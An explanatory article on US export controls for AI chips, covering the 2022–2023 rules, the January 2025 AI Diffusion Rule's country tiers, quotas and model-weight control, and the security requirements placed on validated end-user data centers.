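# Conditions on access to American AI chips: the 2025 country tiers, their repeal, and the full-stack AI export packages

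## How US chip export controls worked before 2025, and what it means to attach conditions to access

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are the US rules that determine which foreign buyers may have the most powerful processors for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS issued the first controls aimed at AI chips, which concerned China, in October 2022. In January 2025 it published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for chip exports to every country and sorted countries into three groups with different terms. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 without enforcing it. It then negotiated with governments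 one at a time and began promoting complete packages of American AI technology. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 rule and imposed new license requirements.

The regimes of 2025 and 2026 differ considerably in detail but share the method of conditioned access, which means supplying a scarce good only to buyers or countries that accept stated obligations. The controls in force before 2025 used this method much less. They mostly sorted buyers by location and ownership, but they created most of the legal mechanisms that the later regimes reused.

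### Why the chips can be withheld

Withholding a good only works if buyers cannot easily get it somewhere else. Nvidia sells more than 90% of data center graphics processors (GPUs), according to Del Sozzo and colleagues in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The two other vendors in their comparison, AMD and Intel, are also American. AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the margin too small to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software is still ahead. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD stays under the same US rules, so the rivalry hardly matters for export control.

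Manufacturing is also concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the widely used H100. These chips depend on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, both of which are in short supply. China is the obvious alternative source, but its output is small. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put Chinese production of AI chips at 1–4% of the US level in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. The paper argues against large sales to China, and its estimate assumes that the United States and its allies keep restricting China's access to chipmaking machines.

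TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so a finished chip can reach a buyer elsewhere in Asia without crossing a US border. Section 734.9 of the EAR, *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, still puts an item made abroad under US jurisdiction when it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or when it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. These rules apply very broadly because advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software and production equipment. Jurisdiction alone does not mean a sale needs a license, so the seller still has to determine whether one is required for the item, destination and customer.

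A contract factory may not know exactly what it is making, so in 2023 BIS gave factories a warning sign to look for in orders from restricted countries or from companies based in countries under arms embargoes. The sign is a chip with more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) combined with high-bandwidth memory. A factory that sees both should assume the product probably needs a license unless it can establish otherwise.

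### One export under the EAR

Suppose a seller has an order for 1,000 H100s from a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates. The seller first classifies the chips under the EAR, which list controlled goods and give each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers or circuit boards containing them fall under ECCN 4A090, so the controls still apply if the seller puts the chips into servers before shipping them.

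Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which means that 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed a manufacturer already prints on its datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. Where a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

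There is one trap. Manufacturers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips over zeros in the data, and BIS counts only the speed without it. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service, explains that the value without it is half, or 1,979. The calculation is then

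1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit format gives the same TPP, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, and one H100 has more than three times that. TPP can be added across chips, which later made it a convenient unit for quotas. The order of 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

After classifying the chips, the seller looks up the destination. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, and the classification entry lists the groups for which BIS requires a license. The seller then checks the end user and the end use. Even if the destination alone doesn't require a license, the seller may still need one if the buyer plans a military use or is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organizations subject to extra restrictions. If a license is required, the seller checks for a license exception, a standing permission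 for exports that meet set terms. If no exception applies, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. For most cases, BIS announces in advance whether it will normally grant the license (a "presumption of approval") or refuse it (a "presumption of denial").

The Emirates order needed a license from November 2023 onward, with a presumption of approval. A year earlier it would have needed none.

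### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the two classification entries and required a license to send items they cover to China, with a presumption of denial for the chips. BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, build autonomous systems and design weapons, including nuclear ones. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens.

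The 2022 control applied to a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China. These were nearly the same as the A100 and H100, but with the transfer rate cut to below the limit. The H800 was also somewhat slower at high-precision computing.

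The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer-rate test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The upper category, 3A090.a, now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category, 3A090.b, covered weaker data-center chips, some with a TPP as low as 1,600. BIS said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of the restricted ones. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, still fell below the thresholds. The Institute for Progress puts its speed at 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which works out to a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower category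 begins for less dense chips.

The 2023 revision also extended the license requirement well beyond China, to Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), the last of which includes China. BIS exempted any country that also appears in group A:5 or A:6, which list closer partners. In January 2025, the website Trade Compliance Resource Hub counted 47 destinations left after that exemption, among them Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Egypt. BIS worried that chips might pass through such places to China. It also worried about Chinese companies that were already buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China.

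The second worry is why a buyer's headquarters came to matter as much as its address. A company needed a license for these chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The table shows how the two tests combined for the most powerful data-center chips.

| Where the chips go | Buyer based elsewhere | Buyer, or its ultimate parent, based in a D:5 country or Macau |
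|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, such as the United Arab Emirates | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of denial |
| All other countries, such as Malaysia or Germany | No license | License, presumption of denial |

BIS created a license exception for data-center chips in the lower performance category and for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Sellers could ship these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting out a 25-day review.

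Malaysia's place in the bottom row mattered because a Malaysian-owned company could import any number of H100s without asking BIS for anything, as could buyers in Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil. The headquarters test would have stopped a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary if the seller knew who owned it. It did not cover a Malaysian company that bought chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers over the network. BIS saw the problem in 2023 and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. In January 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not add license requirements for these five countries until November 2026, when it cited the risk of diversion,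 meaning chips that end up with users or in countries the rules exclude.

### What it means to attach conditions

Under the rules just described, a buyer's treatment depended mostly on things it could do little about, such as its country's group and its parent's nationality. BIS could write conditions into individual licenses, and by the end of 2024 there were signs of a more systematic approach in a program for approving data centers in advance as "validated end users" and in the security terms surrounding Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. Conditioned access makes such terms the center of the policy, so that a buyer can earn better treatment by meeting them.

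Any arrangement of this kind has five parts. The buyer gets a benefit, which may be chips, a larger number of them, or faster and more predictable approval. In return, the buyer takes on an obligation, such as guarding the chips, screening its own customers or removing Chinese equipment. The supplier needs a way to check compliance and a penalty for breaches. The fifth part is the buyer's best alternative to the agreement, which limits what the supplier can ask for.

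Of the five, the check was probably the weakest part of the pre-2025 system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the chip controls depend on someone being able to verify end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power, but provide no means of doing any of this. The paper concludes that chips need built-in verification mechanisms. Inspections and reporting duties are a possible but slower alternative. BIS had shown interest in the hardware approach in 2023, when it invited proposals for chips that could work together at full speed in groups of, say, 256 but could exchange data only very slowly with anything outside the group. The same hardware would serve as both the obligation and the check. Such chips would be useful for modest AI projects but nearly useless for training the largest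 models, and BIS suggested it might exempt them from the controls.

Whether a buyer accepts the terms at all comes down to a simple comparison. Let V be the value of access to the buyer, C the cost of meeting the obligations, and A the value of the best alternative. The buyer takes part only if

V − C ≥ A.

Suppose American chips are worth $100 million a year to a data-center company, and the security measures and audits required to get them would cost it $15 million. Its best alternative, perhaps a mix of Chinese chips and rented capacity, is worth $70 million. The company accepts the conditions because they leave it with $85 million. It would accept conditions costing up to $30 million, the difference in value between the American chips and the alternative. If a better Chinese chip raised the alternative's value to $90 million, that limit would fall to $10 million, and the company would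 reject the original terms.

In late 2025, most buyers outside China had no good alternative to American chips. By the Institute for Progress's figures, Nvidia's H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, and Chinese factories could not meet even domestic demand. But the alternative can improve, and withholding American chips may speed this up. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule warned BIS that foreign manufacturers would start redesigning their products to avoid American components.

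A company that accepts the terms may still break them. Suppose the only penalty for a breach is losing a year's access. The company in the example would then fall back on its alternative and lose $15 million, the difference between 85 and 70. If it could earn an extra $5 million by secretly serving forbidden customers, the penalty would deter it only if it had at least a one in three chance of getting caught. Heavier obligations weaken the penalty because they leave the company with less to lose. If they cost the maximum of $30 million, the company gains nothing over its alternative, and the threat of losing access no longer deters it. The supplier then has to rely on fines or prosecution, which are hard to carry out against a company with no presence in the United States.

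All of this assumes that the supplier will withhold the chips from a buyer who refuses. A buyer who expects to get them anyway has no reason to accept a costly obligation, because refusing is worth the full $100 million. Even a buyer who is unsure may do better by refusing. In the example, the company should hold out if it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to give in, because the expected value of refusing then exceeds $85 million.

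How believable a threat to withhold chips is depends largely on how much the supplier would lose by carrying it out. The supplier loses little when chips are scarce, because another customer is waiting to buy them, but when chips are plentiful each refusal is a lost sale, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to lobby against the policy. Believability also depends on the government's record. In late 2025 President Trump declined to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest Blackwell chips, but about a month later his administration agreed to sales of the H200, which the Institute for Progress rated as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

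## The January 2025 rule: three groups of countries, quotas and exceptions

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and capped how much computing power most countries could import under those licenses. It put Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates under the same terms, though the 2023 controls had treated them differently.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule took effect on January 13, and BIS began counting exports against national quotas that day, but exporters did not have to comply with the rest of the rule until May 15. Comments were also due on May 15, and BIS received 67 (Bureau of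 Industry and Security, 2025). Data centers had until January 15, 2026 to meet some of the security requirements.

### What BIS wanted to achieve

BIS said the rule was meant to keep the most advanced AI models away from countries under US arms embargoes, let vetted buyers elsewhere benefit from the technology, and preserve the American lead in AI. The earlier controls were based on the judgment that even a few chips could help the Chinese military. BIS was now concerned about large quantities, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips working together. It decided to restrict sales on that scale even to friendly countries, since someone could steal or divert the chips or the models trained on them.

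The rule was meant to keep the largest clusters of chips in places with a low risk of diversion and to let companies store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. BIS also hoped that spreading the technology in stages would give researchers time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most powerful ones were widely available. The rule put no new restrictions on people abroad using American models over the internet.

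A limit on quantity does more than prevent smuggling, because it also restricts companies that would never resell a chip. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to stop every country except the United States and selected allies from developing frontier models. The rule's text partly supports this view. BIS wrote that the quotas would let most countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", which implies that it did not want them to develop frontier models.

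### Which chips needed a license

The worldwide requirement covered chips in the upper performance category, 3A090.a, and computers containing them. BIS left less powerful chips, category 3A090.b, under the older geographic rules. Nvidia's H20 therefore did not count toward any quota, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out. BIS also extended the foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, so a processor made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia would fall under the new requirement.

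Two license exceptions exempted much ordinary trade from the license requirement. The first already existed and covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers. BIS expanded it to every country except the embargoed ones, and companies based in those countries remained excluded. The second was new and covered private companies that develop, manufacture or store controlled chips. Under it, a factory in Malaysia could receive processors, build them into servers and ship them on without using any of Malaysia's quota. The factory had to count the chips entering and leaving and could not use them to train AI models.

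BIS said its approach would address only the most serious risks from frontier AI and leave most AI technology alone. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, rejected this claim because the rule covered many mainstream products regardless of their use.

### How the rule sorted countries

The license requirement was the same everywhere, but the chance of avoiding it or getting a license depended on a country's group. Commentators soon called the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

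Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered in these places could buy unlimited chips under a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. In return each buyer signed a one-time certification with three promises:

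- It would not send the chips to users or uses that the EAR prohibit.
- It would not transfer them to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS.
- It would not rent them to such a company for training a model above the rule's threshold for controlled weights.

Most of these buyers had needed no license before, so for chips used at home the main benefit was avoiding the new restrictions. Unlike companies from other countries, their data-center operators could also apply for a single approval to build in most of the world, within limits on how much of their computing power they moved abroad.

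Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS left the strict chip rules for Tier 3 countries and their companies unchanged.

Tier 2 included all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Among them were Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries had very different relations with Washington, and only some had needed licenses before the rule.

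According to BIS, a Tier 1 country had to have government measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the country shared with the United States. BIS published no assessments of individual countries against these criteria, and the rule has no procedure for governments to apply for Tier 1. The Diplomat describes the tier more simply as a list of allies that had openly aligned themselves with American policy toward China.

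BIS drew up a much shorter list for Tier 1 instead of reusing Country Groups A:5 and A:6, its existing lists of closer partners. The new list split both the European Union and NATO. Tier 1 included only 10 of the 27 EU members and 13 of the 32 NATO members, counting the United States. The table shows the members in Tier 2.

| Membership | Countries in Tier 2 |
|---|---|
| EU and NATO | Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
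| EU only | Austria, Malta and probably Cyprus |
| NATO only | Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Turkey |

Cyprus's tier is uncertain because it depends on whether Cyprus counted as a D:5 country. Perkins Coie leaves it off its list of D:5 countries, which would put Cyprus in Tier 2 and bring the number of EU members in that tier to 17.

The tiers divided the EU's single market. A German company could buy 10,000 H100s without a license, but it could not sell any of them to a Polish company without permission from BIS. The exception also required a buyer's parent company to be headquartered in Tier 1, so an Emirati company could not use it by building its data center in France. The company would have needed a license, and the rule is unclear about how BIS would have reviewed the application. The French data center fits both a paragraph that gives a presumption of approval to any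 buyer located or headquartered in Tier 1 and another that applies a quota to any buyer located or headquartered in Tier 2.

### The quantities, converted into chips

BIS set every limit in TPP, so dividing a limit by the H100's 15,832 gives its size in H100s. For the main quota,

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900,

which is the source of the figure of 50,000 chips per country in most accounts of the rule. The other limits convert in the same way.

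| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment that the seller must report to BIS in advance under the low-volume exception | 3,200,000 | 202 |
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| Tier 1 buyer's total at which BIS must receive its certification | 253,000,000 | 15,980 |
| Tier 2 country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,899 |
| The same quota with the maximum increase | 1,580,000,000 | 99,798 |

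These are quantities of computing power, so the number of chips allowed depends on the chip model. A country buying chips twice as powerful as the H100 would reach its quota after about 25,000.

Under the low-volume exception, a buyer in Tier 1 or Tier 2 could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The seller had to ship directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certification that it had not used up its limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries. These chips did not count toward the country quota, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Ten unrelated companies in one country could therefore have imported a total of about 17,000 a year without using any of the quota.

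The order of 1,000 H100s discussed earlier has a TPP of 15.8 million, which is under this limit, so a Malaysian company could still have bought them without a license. For the Emirati data-center company in that example, the rule is contradictory. The section that creates the exception opens it to all countries except Macau and those in D:5, but a general provision omits it from the exceptions that sellers may use for D:1 and D:4 countries, including the Emirates. BIS's explanation matches the broader version, so the omission was probably a drafting error. If so, small orders from the Emirates would have become easier than under the 2023 controls.

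**The country quota.** Larger orders needed a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its quota of 790 million TPP and refuse after that. The quota covered 2025 through 2027, so it averaged fewer than 17,000 H100s a year. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it, nor did chips that had failed or left the country. An applicant had to submit a purchase order for the exact quantity, and the license generally expired after a year. Both rules made it harder for a company to tie up a country's quota with chips it might never buy. BIS promised regular updates on how much of its quota each country had used. The dashboard for this, on its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was last updated on February 10, 2025.

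Every Tier 2 country got the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, was allowed as much as Malta, with about half a million. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, found the method behind the country quotas unclear. BIS explained that it had calculated the separate and much larger allowances for approved companies from the size of cluster needed to train leading models. It gave no comparable calculation for countries, and a uniform figure cannot have reflected each country's needs.

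**The increase for government assurances.** A Tier 2 government could get a quota increase of "up to 100%" by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS would then add the country to a public list. News reports often described the increase as a doubling, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also writes that the limit "can double", but the rule's wording allows smaller increases too. A company applying for a license could propose an increase by naming the foreign officials Washington should negotiate with, but it could not give the assurances itself.

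### The control on model weights

The rule covered AI model weights as well as chips. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and that determine its answers. BIS created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, which it had never controlled this way before. The control applied to a model if its training took 10²⁶ or more operations and its developer had not published the weights.

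BIS chose training operations as the measure because they are a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and because developers set a budget for them before training starts. The rule shows how to estimate the total. In a simple network with N weights, running one piece of data forward through the model takes about 2N operations, and adjusting the weights afterward takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

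6 × N × D operations.

A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion words or word fragments, would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to fall under the control. Operations used in later fine-tuning also counted toward the total. If an unpublished model had produced the data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. Without this provision, a developer could have trained one large model, used it to teach a smaller one, and exported the smaller one freely.

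A Tier 2 country's chip quota was large enough to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, a country that used its entire quota of 50,000 H100s for the run, in one data center, would reach the threshold in about 58 days. A company with the 1,700 chips it could buy in a year under the low-volume exception would need almost five years. The quota was fixed until the end of 2027, however, and BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

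Exporting controlled model weights required a license for every destination. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could use the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception, which also let them keep weights in a Tier 2 country if the facility met certain security standards. BIS would normally refuse a license for companies headquartered anywhere else. It also warned American cloud providers to be suspicious if the US subsidiary of such a company asked to train a controlled model on their machines, since the parent might receive the weights afterward.

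The control also covered models trained abroad. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that put model weights under US jurisdiction if a company had produced them in a data center with controlled chips. An Emirati developer that trained a model above the threshold on H100s in Abu Dhabi would have needed permission from BIS to send its own model to another country.

BIS controlled weights together with chips because a country could get an advanced model either by obtaining the weights of a finished one or by buying enough chips to train its own. BIS considered the rest of a model much easier to get, because developers often publish the basic design and others can reconstruct it. Unlike chips, weights can be copied and sent anywhere in seconds, and one successful theft may be impossible to reverse. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model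 from helping with, say, a biological weapon. People who use a model through its developer's website never have the weights, so BIS could leave that access open.

**The exemption for open weights.** Anyone could still publish weights for the world to download. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best ones to be weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Independent researchers use them to study safety, and small companies have built some of the leading translation tools on them. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result private without falling under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

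BIS did not require a license for closed model weights that were no more capable than the best open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever any developer, American or foreign, published a better open model. A Chinese company could have removed the license requirement for some American models by releasing a strong enough open model of its own. If an open model had matched the best closed ones, the control would no longer have applied to any model.

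### What a country could earn and what its tier fixed

A country's group determined most of its treatment. BIS decided which countries were in Tier 1, and a Tier 2 country that improved its export controls would have met one of the two criteria but gained no right to move up. The basic quota was the same however carefully a government policed smuggling. A company could not avoid its country's restrictions by moving its data center, because its treatment also depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

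The larger quota was the main benefit a Tier 2 government could earn by its own conduct. According to MP-IDSA, the government had to bring its national policy into line with US export policy in return. The rule did not specify what the assurances had to contain or how much they would raise the quota, so a government would have entered the talks without knowing what it would have to give or what it would get. A country that wanted fewer than 50,000 chips would have gained nothing. A country that wanted 80,000 would have gained 30,000, while one that wanted 500,000 would have gained at most 50,000 and remained far short. The official list of governments that had given assurances was empty in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), but BIS had abandoned the rule by then and governments had little reason to join the list.

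A data-center operator in Tier 2 could apply to become a validated end user. If it met detailed security requirements, it could receive far more chips than the country quota allowed, and those chips did not count against the quota. The guidelines for validated end users also called for an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the company's status if either government withdrew.

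Better security would not have let a Tier 2 company hold controlled model weights on the same terms as a Tier 1 company. Even if an approved Emirati operator ran a data center with tens of thousands of H100s to American security standards, BIS would still have presumed that it should deny the operator a license to hold the weights of a controlled model. A British company could have stored the same weights in the Emirates without a license, provided its facility met the security standards.

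## The security requirements for validated end users

To become and remain a validated end user (VEU) under the AI Diffusion Rule, a data-center company had to follow 19 paragraphs of guidelines, on subjects ranging from its shareholders to the windows in its server rooms. Suppliers could then send it chips without a license for each shipment.

### From chip factories to data centers

The VEU program is much older than the AI chip controls. BIS originally used it for companies in China and India, and some approvals still on its list in 2024 dated from 2007. One of these covered the Chinese operations of Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chipmaking machines. Suppliers could send certain equipment, materials and software to the company's listed addresses without applying for a license each time. Approved companies in China could use such goods only for civil purposes, while those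 in India could also use them for military purposes.

In October 2024, a BIS rule opened the validated end user program to data centers (Federal Register 2024). The rule applied to countries where advanced chips already needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates could therefore apply, but those in Malaysia were ineligible because the chips did not need a license there. An approval covered nearly all the controlled goods a data center needed, including goods other than AI chips. BIS expected ten applications.

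Applicants had to describe their security plans, network design, customers and any dealings with blacklisted organizations. The End-User Review Committee then decided on each application. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The committee considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. It could also set conditions case by case, such as inspections or a limit on the computing power a data center could provide to companies from countries of concern, so applicants could not know the full terms beforehand. The January 2025 rule made the terms more predictable by publishing a common list of requirements and fixing how much computing power an approved company could install.

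### Universal and national status

The January rule created two kinds of data-center approval. Universal VEU status was for companies headquartered in Tier 1, and a single approval let them build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. National VEU status was open to companies from any country outside Macau and D:5, including Tier 1 countries, but each approval covered only one country. An Emirati company that wanted data centers in the Emirates and Kenya would have needed two approvals. The owner of the chips had to apply for either status, and if another company operated them, the operator needed its own approval.

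The Bureau of Industry and Security limited universal VEUs by the share of their computing power that they could place abroad:

- A universal VEU could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.
- An American company with this status could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

These percentages applied to the total TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. An American cloud company with 500,000 H100s would have to keep at least 250,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 125,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 35,000 in any one of them. It would need at least four countries to use its whole Tier 2 allowance, because three could hold only 105,000. It could put the remaining 125,000 in Tier 1 partners such as Germany and Japan.

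A company with 500,000 chips worldwide would have to double its total to a million to place 70,000 in the Emirates. Once it reached the 25% limit, it would need three more chips in Tier 1 for every chip it added in Tier 2. The limits thus let American companies expand abroad as long as they grew faster at home.

National VEUs had a fixed allowance that rose over time. The table converts it into H100s.

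| Period | Maximum installed TPP per company and country | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 59,973 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 79,965 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 99,956 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 119,947 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 169,925 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 219,903 |
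| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 269,881 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 319,859 |

Each figure is a running total, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add about 20,000 in the next quarter. BIS set the schedule to keep national VEUs about 12 months behind the leading developers.

By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the standard quota allowed its whole country. BIS did not limit the number of approved companies, and each had its own allowance. Three approved companies in the Emirates could together have installed almost 960,000 H100s. For a country with willing and eligible operators, US decisions on their applications would have mattered much more than the quota.

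National status also allowed a company to place far more chips in a single country than most universal VEUs could have. To put 320,000 H100s in the Emirates under the 7% limit, an American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide. The company could apparently have chosen national status instead, since the percentage limits applied only to universal VEUs, but it would then have needed a separate approval for each country.

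### What the guidelines required

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the requirements in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations. They applied to both kinds of validated end user, with a few differences.

Applicants needed a track record of, or a credible plan for, running secure data centers, obeying US export law and respecting human rights (paragraph 1). An applicant and its parents and subsidiaries could have no ties, including joint research, to military or military-intelligence end users as defined in the EAR (paragraph 2). The company also had to pass an ownership test adapted from the one for American contractors that handle classified information. The test was whether Macau or a D:5 country controlled or influenced the company, taking into account its finances and any history of unauthorized technology transfers (paragraph 13).

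Paragraph 3 went further and required the whole corporate group to follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology companies, even if it had no American owners or offices. An Emirati conglomerate might therefore have had to change its investment plans so that one subsidiary could buy chips. The company also had to tell BIS about any joint ventures with companies from D:5 countries, any shares those companies held in it and any debts it owed them. The only exception was for very small investments in companies listed on a Tier 1 stock exchange.

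Paragraph 3 also required the company to end its dependence on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment from companies in Macau and D:5 countries. The same requirement applied to products on a Federal Communications Commission list of security risks, which includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE. An operator whose network ran on Huawei equipment would probably have had to replace it before applying.

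The company had to agree on a secure shipping plan with its chip supplier, inspect the chips on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days (paragraph 16). When chips reached the end of their life, it had to wipe and dispose of them in a way BIS could verify (paragraph 17). It could not transfer working chips to anyone in or from a D:5 country without permission, or to people working for blacklisted organizations (paragraph 4). A universal VEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries (paragraph 5).

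Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the program US agencies use to approve cloud services (paragraph 14). BIS added nine controls from NIST 800-53, the government's general catalog of security measures. These included test break-ins at the facility and a security operations center. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.

Server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or perimeter sensors, with a response time of 15 minutes. BIS also took some provisions from the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The company had to be able to detect and stop tampering with its hardware and software. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

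Paragraph 8 required a validated end user (VEU) to follow the rule's limits on where companies could store controlled model weights. A VEU had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, and record who used its systems and how (paragraph 15). It also had to limit how much data could leave through any connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. This limit was meant to slow down an intruder copying the weights out in small pieces.

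The rules became stricter if data could flow out fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. A connection that fast had to go through a narrow programming interface, which accepts only a few kinds of request, such as a question for the model. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, for a total of 2 trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter rules would apply from

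2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes per second.

A chatbot sending each user 400 bytes of text per second would reach this rate with just over 300 users at once. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface. Most companies already offer their models to customers this way, so controlling their own engineers' connections was probably harder.

The company had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems (paragraph 18). It could not give unescorted access to anyone on a US sanctions list or anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. Former employees of private companies from those countries could qualify after further checks on their continuing ties. The company also needed a program to detect threats from its own employees.

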